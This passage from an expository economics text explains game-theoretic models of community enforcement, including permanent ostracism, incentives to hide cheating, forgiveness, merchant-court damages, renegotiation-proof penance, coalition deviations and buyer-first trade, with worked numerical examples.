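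The proof therefore uses a history in which everyone except Carol has cheated Bob since he last saw her:

1. Suppose that Bob and Carol, both innocent, meet after some history, disclose everything, and work at an effort a that exceeds a̲.
2. Change Bob's history so that everyone else has shirked on him since the last meeting in it. Carol doesn't know, because she can't observe his other meetings.
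3. Carol speaks first and discloses exactly what she would have disclosed before the change.
4. If Bob discloses everything, he and Carol must shun everyone else for good. They are now an isolated pair and can work at no more than a̲, so Bob's payoff is at most a̲ + a̲².
5. Bob can instead disclose only what he would have known if nobody had cheated him. All of it is true, so he has the evidence for it, and Carol can't tell that anything is missing. She agrees to work at a.
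6. Bob then shirks and gets a + a², which is more than a̲ + a̲². He therefore does better by hiding what happened, which contradicts the assumption that innocent people disclose everything.

In the group of four, if both Ann and Dave have cheated Bob, honesty brings him 2 and concealment brings him 2.15.

The fifth step shows why Carol can't protect herself by demanding more information before she agrees to high stakes. Even if somebody has cheated Bob, he can show her anything that would have satisfied her if nobody had. Random stakes don't help either, because the gain from shirking rises faster than the stakes, so uncertainty makes concealment more attractive on average. If Bob and Carol were equally likely to work at 0.5 or at 1.7, he could expect 2.67 from shirking, compared with 2.31 if the effort were always at the average of 1.1.

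The rules must be credible even after unlikely histories, so the theorem covers the history in the proof even though nobody cheats in equilibrium. That history requires only one act of cheating in a group of three, but in a group of ten, eight people would have to cheat Bob between two of his meetings with Carol.

For large groups, this makes the result depend heavily on the first feature, which requires a victim to stay honest even when almost everyone has cheated him. Ali and Miller (2022) acknowledge that permanent ostracism takes its principle to a "logical extreme", and that innocent traders might stop trading with one another after several others have cheated. If a group let a victim stop cooperating altogether in that situation, the proof would no longer apply.

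The theorem extends to networks in which some people never deal with each other, and to pairs that meet at different rates. Each pair can sustain only as much effort as it could alone. If Bob meets Ann every week and Carol once a year, his frequent dealings with Ann do not raise the limit on his work with Carol.

### Buyers and sellers

In their 2022 paper, Ali and Miller prove a similar result for the market in which each buyer trades with each seller. Buyers also meet other buyers, and sellers meet other sellers, only to exchange news. A message is just a list of traders whom the speaker accuses of cheating, without evidence. The price and the delivery can depend only on which traders the two trading partners know to be guilty. Ali and Miller show in Proposition 0 that if both buyers and sellers can gain by shirking, trade under permanent ostracism never exceeds the two-party limit.

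In the first running example (c(q) = q²/2, λ = 1, r = 2), two buyers and two sellers could trade 1/2 per meeting under public information. Suppose one buyer knows that the other buyer and one seller have cheated, but the seller he is about to trade with doesn't know. If he tells her, each has only the other left to trade with. They can then trade at most 2/9 at a price of 2/27, which gives him 4/27 at this meeting and at every later one. Together, these payoffs are worth 2/9 to him today.

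If the buyer keeps quiet, the seller delivers the usual amount, q, and he can take it without paying. He is therefore honest only if q ≤ 2/9. This equals the two-party limit because a buyer at that limit is indifferent between paying and taking one last delivery for free.

The general proof has the same steps as the one for partners, but it assumes that the buyer can get no more from honesty than he would get by trading at the limit. This is true in this example, and for any cost proportional to q² if β is at most 1/2. It fails for the more patient pair with c(q) = q² and β = 2/3, whose buyer prefers a delivery of 1/3 at a price of 1/6 to trading at the two-party limit of 4/9, or 0.444. If he could expect that smaller deal after telling the truth, honesty would be worth 0.5 to him. His temptation to hide cheating would then rule out trade above 0.5, but the argument would not rule out trade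 between 0.444 and 0.5.

Giving traders more chances to talk doesn't remove the incentive to hide cheating. A trader who plans to exploit a partner's ignorance has no reason to inform him at an earlier meeting where they only talk. The result depends on both sides being able to gain by shirking, because a trader who can't has no such reason to keep quiet.

### Evidence and public meeting times

Bob already has perfect evidence of the cheating but chooses not to show it, and Carol doesn't know there is any to ask for. Better evidence would therefore not help her.

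If everyone could see when each pair met, Carol would know that Bob had met Ann and could ask him for the details. Partners who had both worked would willingly share them, so Carol could take a refusal as a sign that something had gone wrong and treat Bob as guilty. Bob would therefore do better to show her that Ann had cheated him. Economists call this *unravelling*. People with good news disclose it, so others assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Ali and Miller conclude that permanent ostracism works in this case. They suggest that partners could get the same result by signing and time-stamping a notice before each meeting and sending it to a public register.

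Such a register works only if partners can also prove what they did. If it showed only that Ann and Bob had met, both could claim that they had worked. Ann and Bob would each want Carol to believe this in order to cheat her next.

*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies a large population of strangers who change partners every period and see one another's records. After each dealing, a player can erase the new entry from their own record. Partners can't see how many dealings someone has had, so they don't know whether anything is missing, which prevents unravelling. Pei compares this to Yelp, which shows a restaurant's ratings but not how many people have eaten there. He also cites Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who found that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied.

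A player who can always erase the latest entry never has to accept a worse record, so the community can reward good conduct but can't punish bad conduct. Players who stay long enough either seldom cooperate or reach a record so good that they gain nothing more by cooperating. Pei proves that if shirking is always better in a single dealing, players with long enough expected lifespans almost never cooperate in any equilibrium, however patient they are. This result is harsher than Ali and Miller's, partly because Pei's strangers have no lasting relationships, whereas Bob and Carol can still fall back on what they can enforce as a pair.

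### The timing of meetings and reports

In Ali and Miller's main model, meetings can happen at any moment. If meetings can happen only on fixed dates, permanent ostracism can support slightly more work than bilateral enforcement. Their online appendix gives an example in which at most one pair among Ann, Bob and Carol meets in each period. Two partners work above the two-party limit only if one of them can show that, in the previous period, he or she met the third person and both of those people worked. Otherwise, the partners work at the limit.

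Suppose Ann cheated Bob in the previous period, and he now meets Carol. Bob gains nothing by keeping quiet about Ann. He has no honest meeting with her to show Carol, so he and Carol will work at the two-party limit whether or not he reports Ann.

The higher effort is available only when two meetings come in quick succession. With λ = 1, partners would qualify for it at about 15% of their meetings if periods are monthly, but at only about 0.5% if periods are daily. In a group of n people, effort can exceed the two-party limit only if the partners report a meeting from the last n − 2 periods, because that is how long it takes for everyone else to cheat the same victim. As periods become shorter, the gain over bilateral enforcement disappears.

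What Bob hides can also depend on the order in which he and Carol report. If Carol reports first, Bob learns what she knows before he decides what to hide. If they report at the same time, he has to guess. Suppose he and Carol will work at the two-party limit if both report Ann, but will do almost no work together from then on if only one does. If Bob is nearly certain that Ann has cheated Carol too, he expects Carol to report Ann, so he reports her too.

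This works only if Bob becomes convinced, as soon as Ann cheats him, that she has already cheated Carol. That is a strange conclusion when nobody expected Ann to cheat. Ali and Miller's type of equilibrium permits this conclusion because it places almost no restrictions on what people believe after an event that was never supposed to happen. The arrangement also punishes an innocent pair because only one of them had news to report.

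Ali and Miller show that two conditions restore the original result. First, innocent partners must never work below the two-party limit. Second, a victim who has just been cheated by everyone except his current partner must think there is some chance that this partner still believes everyone is innocent, and almost no chance that the partner has already heard about the meetings in which he was cheated.

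Public announcements are fragile in a similar way. Suppose Ann and Bob can both announce what happened to the whole group immediately after each meeting. If each expects the other to reveal it, neither gains by hiding it, so both may as well reveal it, and the group could reach the public-information limit. But Ann and Bob would both prefer that neither revealed anything. If announcing took even a little effort, or if one of them had to announce first, both would keep quiet.

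### Paying the whistleblower

Carol could also pay Bob for telling her about Ann. At an effort of 1.25, he gains 0.81 by keeping quiet, so a payment of that size would be enough to make him honest. Carol could afford it, because her partnership with Bob would be worth 2 to her, counting the present meeting. Bob could refuse to work with her if she didn't pay.

However, she would never pay more than 2, because above that she would do better to let the partnership end. With a payment of 2, honesty would be worth 4 to Bob, and the condition a + a² ≤ 4 limits effort to 1.56. This limit is the same for a group of any size, since it comes from the case in which Bob and Carol are the only innocent people left. A group of ten that could reach an effort of 9 under public information could reach only 1.56 by paying for reports.

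Ali and Miller prove a general version of this bound. A person who hides others' cheating and then shirks can't gain more than the best payoff they could get in any two-party equilibrium with the same partner. That equilibrium can be as lopsided as the pair can enforce, which leaves more room for a reward than an equal split of the gains would. Ali and Miller don't show that any equilibrium reaches the bound.

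In the buyer-seller example, the seller could reward a buyer's report with one free delivery. Delivering 2/9 without payment would cost her 2/81, exactly what her future trade with him is worth. Honesty would then be worth 8/27 to the buyer instead of 2/9, so the most they could trade without tempting him to hide cheating would rise from 0.222 to 0.296, still well below the 0.5 that public information would allow.

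### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem predicts that people who rely on permanent ostracism will keep their deals as small as if each pair had to enforce its deals by itself. It doesn't predict that real victims will keep quiet, because nobody cheats in these equilibria.

It also assumes that people care only about their own payoffs from trade. A victim who was angry with Ann or felt a duty to warn Carol might report the cheating anyway. At an effort of 1.25, that feeling would have to be worth at least 0.81 to Bob, about two-thirds of what he normally gains from a meeting. The stronger such feelings are, the further a group could go beyond the two-party limit.

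The theorem covers only permanent ostracism, so it doesn't rule out other ways for third parties to raise the limit when traders choose what to reveal. Contagion, a different punishment, raises it without any communication. A market could also use permanent ostracism to discipline only its sellers, for example, and leave each seller to deal with her own buyers' cheating. Ali and Miller mention this arrangement but don't analyse it.

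Other arrangements let the cheat return. *Seeking Relationship Support* (Miller and Tan, 2026) describes equilibria based on restitution, in which any two partners who share a third partner can sustain high cooperation, even though each person sees only their own dealings. In Ali and Miller's 2016 paper, the group eventually forgives Ann, so Bob can expect to work with her again and has more to lose by shirking on Carol.

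## Forgiveness, compensation and settlement after cheating

Forgiveness gives Bob a reason to stay honest with Carol after Ann has cheated him. If he cheats Carol, the group will shun him too, and he may still be an outcast when Ann is forgiven and returns. Ali and Miller show that this prospect can raise the limit above what a pair can sustain, though only barely in a small group.

### Letting the cheat back in

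In one arrangement, each person has a clock that rings at random, on average μ times a year, and that everyone can hear. Nobody works with a cheat until the cheat's own clock rings, and then the group forgives that person completely.

Innocent partners keep working at the same effort no matter how many others are guilty. Bob therefore loses nothing by telling Carol that Ann cheated, as he would under permanent ostracism. The difficulty is keeping him willing to work at that effort when he knows that others have cheated.

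In the model, only the first person Ann cheats spreads the news. If she then cheats someone else, she shows that person evidence of who the first victim was, and the later victim keeps quiet. This odd rule keeps the model manageable because, once Ann has cheated Bob, nothing she does with her other partners can slow the news, so she has no reason to treat some of them well. The evidence must be real, because otherwise Ann could silence Bob by inventing an earlier victim.

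The limit depends on the case in which Bob and Carol are the only innocent people left in a group of n. Nothing Bob does today affects what happens after his own clock next rings, so only the time until then matters. If he cheats Carol, he loses two things, measured here per unit of effort:

- her cooperation until his clock rings, worth λ/(r + μ)
- the cooperation of each guilty person whose clock rings before his, worth λμ/[(r + μ)(r + 2μ)]

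When μ is small, forgiveness reduces the first loss by about λμ/r² and adds about λμ/r² for each of the n − 2 guilty people. With three people the two effects cancel out, so the arrangement can't help Ann, Bob and Carol by themselves. With more people, the net addition is (n − 3)λμ/r². Against this, a dishonest Bob may be able to cheat the returning partners before Carol warns them, which is worth about (n − 2)λμ/[r(r + 2λ)]. Forgiveness raises the limit if the addition is larger, and this simplifies to the condition in Ali and Miller's theorem:

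r < 2λ(n − 3)

Suppose Dave joins the group and λ = r = 1, which meets the condition. Ali and Miller's online appendix gives the constraint for four people. In the effort game, with these values of λ and r, it becomes:

1 + a ≤ [1 + (1 + 4μ)/((1 + μ)(1 + 2μ))] / [1 + μ/((1 + μ)(3 + μ))]

The right-hand side is largest when μ is about 0.05, where it equals 2.008. The highest effort is therefore about 1.008, compared with 1 for a pair and 3 under public information. With μ at 0.05, the group takes 20 years on average to forgive anyone. People who discount at 100% a year hardly care what happens in 20 years, but quicker forgiveness would weaken the punishment too much. If the clocks ring more often than about once every nine years, the four cannot sustain as much effort as a pair.

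Larger groups gain more. The same formulas give a limit of 1.31 for ten people and about 1.9 for a hundred. Ann has an even chance of reaching each of her other partners before her first victim does, so in a large group she can cheat about half of them. She still loses all her relationships, so the limit approaches but never reaches 2, twice that of a pair. This bound does not apply to contagion, because every victim passes the breakdown on.

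The clocks must also ring independently. Suppose a single clock forgives everyone at once, like the amnesty Ellison used to soften contagion. If Bob cheats Carol, he returns at the same moment as Ann and Dave, so he misses none of their cooperation. He loses only Carol's cooperation, and only until the next amnesty, so the limit is λ/(r + μ). The limit is 0.95 at μ = 0.05 and is highest at μ = 0, when the group never forgives.

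### Working off the guilt

A cheat can also earn readmission instead of waiting for it. In Ali and Miller's three-person arrangement, Ann, who has cheated, redeems herself by working at one meeting while her partner does nothing. The effort cancels out what she gains by coming back, so once both partners know what she did, her future payoff is zero, the same as if they never forgave her.

Ann can still try to reach Carol before Bob does, so her temptation is the same as under contagion, and so is the limit, 1.25 when λ = r = 1. Ali and Miller show that no equilibrium with constant effort can exceed this limit in a group of three where partners see only their own meetings. Unlike contagion, redemption lets Bob and Carol go on working together. Bob has good reason to stay honest because he can expect Ann to return and, if he meets her before Carol does, to do all the work at that meeting.

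At an effort of 1.25, Ann's two relationships are worth 2.5 to her, so she should have to exert an effort of about 1.58, which has a cost of 2.5. The formula in the appendix adds the gain from one more meeting, which raises the cost to 3.75. Ann would refuse to bear that cost to keep relationships worth 2.5. Correcting the formula doesn't change the limit, because the constraints that Ali and Miller check for Bob also hold at the lower cost.

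They have not extended this arrangement to four people. With three, Ann can work out when both of the others know she cheated. In a larger group, people may disagree about who is guilty without realising that they disagree, and a cheat can't tell who expects her to pay.

### Making the cheat pay damages

In both arrangements the news travels by word of mouth. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, instead centre their model on a judge who hears complaints and keeps records but cannot seize goods or imprison anyone. The model was inspired by the Law Merchant, the commercial code that medieval merchants developed for themselves.

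In the model no two traders ever meet twice, and nothing a trader does can reach a future partner through a chain of other dealings. Neither bilateral enforcement nor contagion can work, so without the judge everybody cheats. With the judge, each meeting goes as follows:

1. Each trader can pay a fee Q to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade. Honest trade gives each of them 1, while a trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1.
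3. A victim who paid the fee can complain, at a cost of C.
4. The judge, who always finds out the truth, awards damages J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs the cheat f(J), which may exceed J because some value is lost in the transfer.
6. The judge records any refusal.

A trader who asks and finds an unpaid judgment refuses to deal honestly. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, the system holds together when:

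(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The left-hand side is the value of staying in good standing, so when the first inequality holds, the cheat does better by paying damages than by refusing. Damages must also cost the cheat at least α − 1, his gain from cheating, and bring the victim at least the cost of complaining.

Traders also have a selfish reason to ask about their partners. A merchant who doesn't pay the fee to check his partner's record can't complain afterwards, so his partner would cheat him. Without this rule, everyone would prefer to let others pay for the checks. Milgrom and colleagues describe the system as bundling a service to the trader with a service to the community.

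The sums can be large. In one of their examples, cheating pays 7 and honest trade pays 1, the fee is a third of the profit from honest trade, complaining costs 3, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. With δ = 0.9, future trade is worth ⅔ × 9 = 6. Damages that cost the cheat 6 cancel the gain from cheating, and the 3 that reaches the victim just covers the cost of complaining. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the traders pay only the fee.

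Milgrom and colleagues fix the size of the deal, but we can use the effort game to work out how the fee changes the limit. If ten partners with λ = r = 1 each pay a fee of 1 per meeting, each stays honest if a² ≤ 9(a − 1), so the highest effort they can sustain is 7.85. That is less than the 9 they could reach with free public information, but far more than the 1 that each pair could sustain alone. A fee above 2.25 would make the system unworkable at any effort.

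Compensation also removes Bob's reason for keeping quiet. When he complains, Ann pays him and stays in business, so he gains money without losing a partner.

All this assumes an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to report a false judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. In their equilibrium the trader refuses and forgoes one trade, because anyone who pays once will face the same demand at every later trade. The judge then earns no fee and would have done better not to ask. This equilibrium requires α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ), or 6.33 in the example. Cheating yields 7 in the example, which is above that limit, so a trader would rather pay a small bribe, cheat his partner and give up on future trade.

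Milgrom and colleagues leave a more difficult problem open. A cheat could bribe the judge to hide a genuine judgment, and both would profit.

Scholars disagree about how far real merchants relied on such judges. Milgrom and colleagues had the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries in mind, but Edwards and Ogilvie find in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions enforced contracts there.

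### Private deals with the cheat

Regular trading partners can privately agree to ignore the ban and keep trading, as Carol and Ann could when they meet after Ann has cheated Bob. Merchants who never meet again can't make such an agreement, because neither could trust the other to keep it.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast raised this worry in a 1994 study of medieval merchant guilds, which threatened to boycott any ruler who failed to protect their members. As Ali and colleagues describe the argument, an individual merchant could profit by trading with a boycotted city at whatever level the two could enforce on their own. The ruler would then lose less from the boycott and have less reason to protect merchants.

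Suppose that λ = r = 1 in the effort game and that everyone learns of cheating at once. If Ann cheats, Bob refuses to work with her again, but Carol settles with her at the two-party limit of 1. Ann then loses 2a − 1 instead of 2a, so she stays honest only if a² ≤ 2a − 1. This holds only at a = 1, so the settlement leaves Carol's threat adding nothing to Bob's.

If everyone in a group of n except the victim settles with the cheat in this way, the limit falls from n − 1 to n − 2, so ten people could still sustain an effort of 8. Private deals therefore do the most harm in small groups, where the victim's own punishment is a large part of the threat but third parties must add to it.

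Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan reached a related conclusion in 2012 for people who exchange favours of a fixed size. In their model, failing to return a favour automatically ends that relationship, and the people involved can renegotiate all the others. They also required any damage to stay near where it began. Only networks with a particular shape, which they called "social quilts", could sustain favours under both conditions.

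### Penance

In *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, Ali and colleagues reply that these results depend on treating the cheat and the punisher alike after someone cheats. If both lose from a punishment, both will want to end it, but a punisher who profits from it has no reason to settle for less.

Under penance, the cheat works once for nothing before cooperation resumes. If Ann cheats in the two-person effort game with a limit of 1, penance is as harsh for her as grim trigger, but Bob gets 2 at that meeting instead of the usual 1. Ann would like to skip the penance, but Bob would be worse off if he agreed. If she refuses to do it, she owes the same penance at the next meeting.

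Buyers and sellers can do the same. In the first running example, a buyer who has cheated would pay the usual 2/27 at the next meeting and receive nothing, and a seller who has cheated would deliver 2/9 for free. In each penance, the offender loses exactly what their future trade is worth, so the two-party limit stays the same.

The same holds in a group if everyone can see everything. After cheating, Ann owes one meeting of unpaid work to whichever partner she meets next, even if that partner isn't the victim, and everybody else carries on as usual. Three people with λ = r = 1 can sustain an effort of 2. Working at that effort unpaid lowers Ann's payoff by 4, and her two relationships are worth 2 each, so her net payoff is zero. If she meets Carol first, Carol gets 6 from that meeting instead of 2 and won't want to excuse her from the work.

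Private deals then don't reduce what a group of n can reach, which is still (n − 1)λ/r. Ali and colleagues first prove this for deals that copy behaviour the group already expects after some other history. They then also allow deals that switch to a better arrangement that is itself safe from such deals. Penance as described might not survive this stricter test, but they prove that some arrangement with the same effort does.

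If partners see only their own meetings, Carol can't collect a penance she doesn't know Ann owes. The news has to spread by contagion, which gives pairs a reason to make private deals, because two people who have stopped working together could both gain by starting again. Ali and colleagues therefore let each person shirk on each partner only once. When the two next meet, they both know something has gone wrong, so they settle. If one of them shirked first, that person does penance, and the pair then works at the two-party limit.

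The punishment is weaker when both shirk at the same meeting. They can't both do penance, since one person's penance is the other's reward, so they go straight to the two-party limit. A cheat who meets a partner whom the breakdown has already reached therefore keeps part of that relationship. For three people with λ = r = 1, the constraint becomes:

3a ≥ (4/3)(a + a²) + 1/6

The last term is what a cheat can expect to keep through such settlements, and it lowers the limit from 1.25 to 1.14. Ali and colleagues don't rule out a better arrangement, but by their upper bound, no settlement-proof arrangement could exceed 1.17 if partners normally work equally hard.

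The table below compares the limits on effort when λ = r = 1. The forgiveness column uses the best forgiveness rate for each group.

| People | Pair alone | Forgiveness by separate clocks | Contagion with settlement | Contagion without settlement | Public information, with or without settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 9 |
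| 100 | 1 | about 1.9 | about 18 | about 19 | 99 |

Private settlements reduce the effort that contagion can support by 13% in a group of ten, and by less than 3% in a group of a hundred. Ali and colleagues prove that this proportional loss approaches zero as the group grows. This is because the effort at stake grows with the group, but the amount a cheat keeps from each settlement depends on what a pair can do alone, which stays the same.

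Settlement is harmless again when all the third-party punishment falls on one person. Ali and colleagues consider an employer with many workers who deal only with her but can talk to one another. If she fails to pay one worker, each of the others can settle with her on terms that make her do the penance, even if that other worker shirked at the same meeting. The workers never need to punish each other, so the problem of two people who both owe penance doesn't arise.

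### Deviating together

Instead of renegotiating their plan for the future, two people might keep it but agree to break it together for a day. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, study groups that can do this whenever every member gains, after accounting for how others will respond later.

Grim trigger fails when the players can agree to suspend the punishment. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3. Grim trigger deters either player from cheating alone if the discount factor is at least 1/3. But after someone has cheated, both players gain by agreeing to cooperate for one period, because each gets 2 instead of 0 and neither has any future cooperation to lose. Ali and Liu prove that the same problem affects every plan in which the players always act alike, unless the best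 outcome in which they act alike needs no enforcement.

A plan can deter joint deviations by using scapegoats. For each group that might break the plan, it names one member to be punished as if he or she had acted alone. That member then refuses to join, and the group can't act without every member's consent. If players are patient enough and no two of them have identical interests, any outcome that can be sustained against individual deviations can also be sustained against joint ones.

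This is a folk theorem, so it doesn't determine how much a pair with a given β can trade. It also lets members of a deviating group hold each other to their agreement for one period, which Ann and Bob can't do, because without a court either could cheat on a secret deal as easily as on an open one. Ali and Liu also analyse groups whose members can betray one another, and find that patient players can support the same payoffs.

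Secret payments defeat the scapegoat method, because the others can compensate whoever will take the blame. In Ali and Liu's example, a firm buys ten units a period from two suppliers. Each unit is worth 1 to the firm and costs nothing to make, and either supplier could provide all ten. With a discount factor of 2/3, the three can sustain a split in which the firm keeps 4 and each supplier gets 3.

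Suppose the firm and one supplier consider cutting out the other. If everyone can see what they pay each other, the plan can respond to their terms:

- If the firm takes at least 4, the suppliers earn nothing from then on. The supplier who joined in gets at most 6 once, which averages out to 2 per period, so she refuses.
- If the firm takes less than 4, nothing changes afterwards. The firm has lost money and refuses.

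If the terms are secret, the plan can't treat these cases differently. Suppose it punishes both suppliers whatever the terms. The firm and its accomplice can then both gain if the firm gives her all 10 today, an average of 3.33 for her, and keeps all 10 in every later period, an average of 6.67 for itself. Ali and Liu prove that no other plan can prevent this, and the firm ends up with everything.

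### Renegotiating without the outsider

A group that keeps renegotiating also finds it hard to punish anyone outside the negotiations. Miller and Watson's preliminary paper *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (2025) divides the players into insiders, who meet from time to time to agree on what everyone should do next, and outsiders, who don't take part. Insiders can't commit to sticking with today's plan at their next meeting.

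Suppose the insiders promise to punish an outsider for the next ten years. When they meet again, they will choose whatever suits them best at that point, regardless of what the outsider did in the past. Miller and Watson prove that an outsider's prospects after each renegotiation do not depend on what happened before. A threat against an outsider therefore lasts only until the insiders next meet. If they meet in every period, the only way to make an outsider do more than is in its immediate interest is to pay it within the period.

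Insiders can still discipline one another, because a later agreement can shift gains from one insider to another without making insiders worse off as a group. This gives them a reason to pay outsiders what they promised.

Miller and Watson apply the model to climate agreements. In an example with three identical countries, each would choose an abatement effort of 0.5 if it considered only its own interest. If two of them form a coalition and are patient enough that enforcement does not constrain them, the formulas give an effort of 1 for each member and 1.5 for the outsider. The coalition pays the outsider for the extra effort, but less than its full cost, because the outsider also benefits from it.

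## Trade in which only one side can shirk

Bob hides Ann's cheating because he can then take advantage of Carol's trust. A buyer who must pay before the seller delivers has no such opportunity. In the first running example, having the buyer pay first triples what a pair can trade. It also lets permanent ostracism raise the limit further, because buyers no longer have a reason to hide cheating.

### When the buyer pays first

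Suppose that the buyer and seller no longer act at the same time, and that she sees the payment before she decides what to deliver. If the buyer pays too little, she delivers nothing, and the two trade as usual at their next meeting. He gains nothing by underpaying, so he will pay any price up to what the delivery is worth to him:

p ≤ q

The seller can still keep the money and deliver nothing, so her constraint remains c(q) ≤ βp. At the highest price the buyer will pay, p = q, the two-party limit becomes:

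c(q)/q = β

The buyer's β drops out because his payment now secures a delivery at the same meeting.

In the first running example (c(q) = q²/2, λ = 1, r = 2), the limit rises from 2/9 to 2/3 without any third party. At a price of 2/3, the seller would save 2/9 by shirking and lose future gains worth ½ × (2/3 − 2/9) = 2/9. The joint gain per meeting rises from 0.198 to 0.444, or 89% of the maximum. A pair that meets once a year can reach the efficient level at a discount rate of up to 1, compared with 0.41 for simultaneous trade.

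At the limit the seller gets the whole joint gain, because she needs all of it to stay honest. The buyer would prefer a smaller delivery of 1/3 at a price of 1/6, which gives him 0.167 and her 0.111. Both still do better than at the simultaneous limit, where he gets 0.148 and she gets 0.049.

If the seller delivers before the buyer pays, only the buyer can shirk. Ali and Miller give the same limit for this order, but the split of the gain is reversed. The price at the limit is 2/9, which just covers the seller's cost, so the buyer gets the whole gain.

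In the second running example, moving in turn helps only if one partner works harder than the other. Suppose λ = r = 1 and Ann works before Bob does. She can't gain by shirking, because he would respond by doing nothing, but he can still save a² by shirking after she has worked. If they work equally hard, his constraint keeps the limit at 1. If Ann works at 1.3 instead, Bob has more to lose, so he is willing to work at 1.22. She then gains 1.02 per meeting and he gains 1.50, compared with 1 each at the equal limit.

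### Why buyers report honestly

Now B buyers trade with S sellers, and every buyer pays first. Traders can also share news with others on their own side of the market. Only sellers can cheat, so only they face ostracism.

A seller who cheats one buyer may reach others before the news does. Let v be the value to her, just after she cheats, of receiving one unit if she meets a given other buyer before he hears about her. She stays honest if:

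c(q) + (B − 1)pv ≤ B(λ/r)(p − c(q))

Setting p = q gives the limit:

c(q)/q = [Bλ − (B − 1)rv]/(r + Bλ)

The traders could reach this if somebody forced them all to tell the truth about one another. Ali and Miller (2022, Proposition 1) prove that traders can also reach it through permanent ostracism, even when they choose what to say.

In their equilibrium, a buyer pays q to every seller he believes innocent and nothing to a seller he believes guilty. Innocent sellers deliver if the buyer has paid in full. Everyone reports all the cheating they know of, except that sellers say nothing about themselves. The proof checks each trader's incentives:

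1. A buyer's payment affects only the current meeting. If he underpays an innocent seller, she delivers nothing, and a guilty seller delivers nothing whatever he pays.
2. A buyer's reports don't affect what he gets at any meeting, so he loses nothing by telling the truth.
3. An innocent seller has the same future trade to lose however many other sellers have cheated, because her trade is with buyers and nobody ostracises them. She can therefore stay honest and report other sellers without losing anyone's trust.
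4. A seller who has cheated one buyer does best to cheat the others too.

A seller who has already cheated might deliver honestly to the next buyer to slow the spread of the news, so the fourth step needs an argument. Ali and Miller adapt Ellison's argument that one more defection does less damage once a breakdown is under way. At the limit, an innocent seller is indifferent between delivering and cheating for the first time, so a guilty seller will cheat if one more informed buyer harms her less than it would harm an innocent seller. To show that it does, they fix an order of meetings and identify the buyers who would learn of her guilt only through the extra informed buyer. This group can only shrink if more people know at the start. Averaging over all possible orders of meetings completes the proof.

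The second step fails when both sides can shirk, because a buyer who reports other traders' cheating loses some of his partner's trust. If the buyer pays first, the seller doesn't need to consider how much the buyer has to lose.

Buyers don't need evidence for this result, and a few sellers who always cheat don't ruin the market for the rest.

### Two buyers and two sellers

Suppose that every pair among two buyers and two sellers meets once a year on average, either to trade or to talk, and that r = 2. A seller has just cheated one of the buyers. Three kinds of meeting can change her prospects, each at a rate of 1 per year:

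- She meets the other buyer and cheats him too.
- The cheated buyer warns the other buyer.
- The cheated buyer tells the other seller.

A unit received at the first of these meetings, if that meeting is of one given kind, is worth 1/(2 + 3) = 0.2 today. The cheat's chance to cheat the other buyer at that first meeting is therefore worth 0.2. If the other seller hears first, both she and the cheated buyer can warn the other buyer. The cheat's remaining chance is then again worth 0.2, because either of them could reach him before the cheat does. Adding the two routes gives v = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24.

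The limit is therefore c(q)/q = (2 − 2 × 0.24)/4 = 0.38, or q = 0.76. At that level, a seller who cheats saves 0.289 and expects 0.182 more from the other buyer, for a total of 0.471, which equals the value of her future trade with both. Once she has cheated one buyer, delivering honestly to the other would cost 0.289 and preserve a chance worth at most 0.182, so she cheats him as well.

| Arrangement, with two buyers and two sellers | Both act at once | Buyer pays first |
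|---|---|---|
| Each pair alone | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Permanent ostracism, traders choose what to report | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Public information | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from the order of moves. Word of mouth adds only 0.09, because people in this market talk no more often than they trade. If the two buyers talked once a month, the limit would be 0.93, even without help from the sellers.

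### Reasons to stay silent or lie

The result holds only if buyers never become sellers. Ali and Miller note that if buyers sometimes sell, a buyer who knows of cheating may hide it so that he can shirk the next time he sells. Paying first removes his temptation to shirk only when he is the buyer.

Competing sellers may also have reasons to lie, since each can win customers by disgracing a rival. Buyers can then ignore what sellers say and rely on one another. In the four-trader example, removing the route through the other seller raises v from 0.24 to 0.25 and lowers the limit only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.75.

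A more serious problem is that, in the proof, buyers neither gain nor lose by reporting honestly. A selfish buyer therefore keeps quiet if writing a complaint takes any effort or if the seller might take revenge. Ali and Miller suggest rewarding buyers for reports, or obscuring who complained so that a seller can't retaliate against one person. But if reports need no evidence, a buyer could collect the reward by accusing an honest seller.

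A buyer can also profit by threatening to make a false accusation. Suppose that a buyer in the four-trader example pays nothing and tells the seller that he will call her a cheat unless she delivers 0.76 anyway. Delivering costs her 0.289. If everyone believed the accusation, she would lose future trade worth 0.471 but could still expect 0.182 from cheating the other buyer before he heard, so her net loss would also be 0.289. She would therefore give in to a slightly smaller demand, under the same threat that makes her deliver when he has paid.

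Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, show that such threats can destroy cooperation completely. In their model, a client hires a new contractor each period. The contractor works first, then the client decides how much to pay, and the contractor posts a message that all later contractors see. Effort e is worth e to the client and costs the contractor c(e). If contractors complain only when the client fails to pay for good work, the highest effort they can sustain satisfies c(e) = δe, unless the efficient level is lower. With c(e) = e²/2 and δ = 1/3, that effort is 2/3, the same as for a lasting pair in the running example, and the client pays 2/9.

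If contractors can make threats before the client pays, a contractor can do no work and threaten to complain unless he gets slightly less than 2/9. The client would lose future gains worth 2/9 if he complained, so she pays. Every contractor prefers this to working, and the only equilibrium has no effort and no pay.

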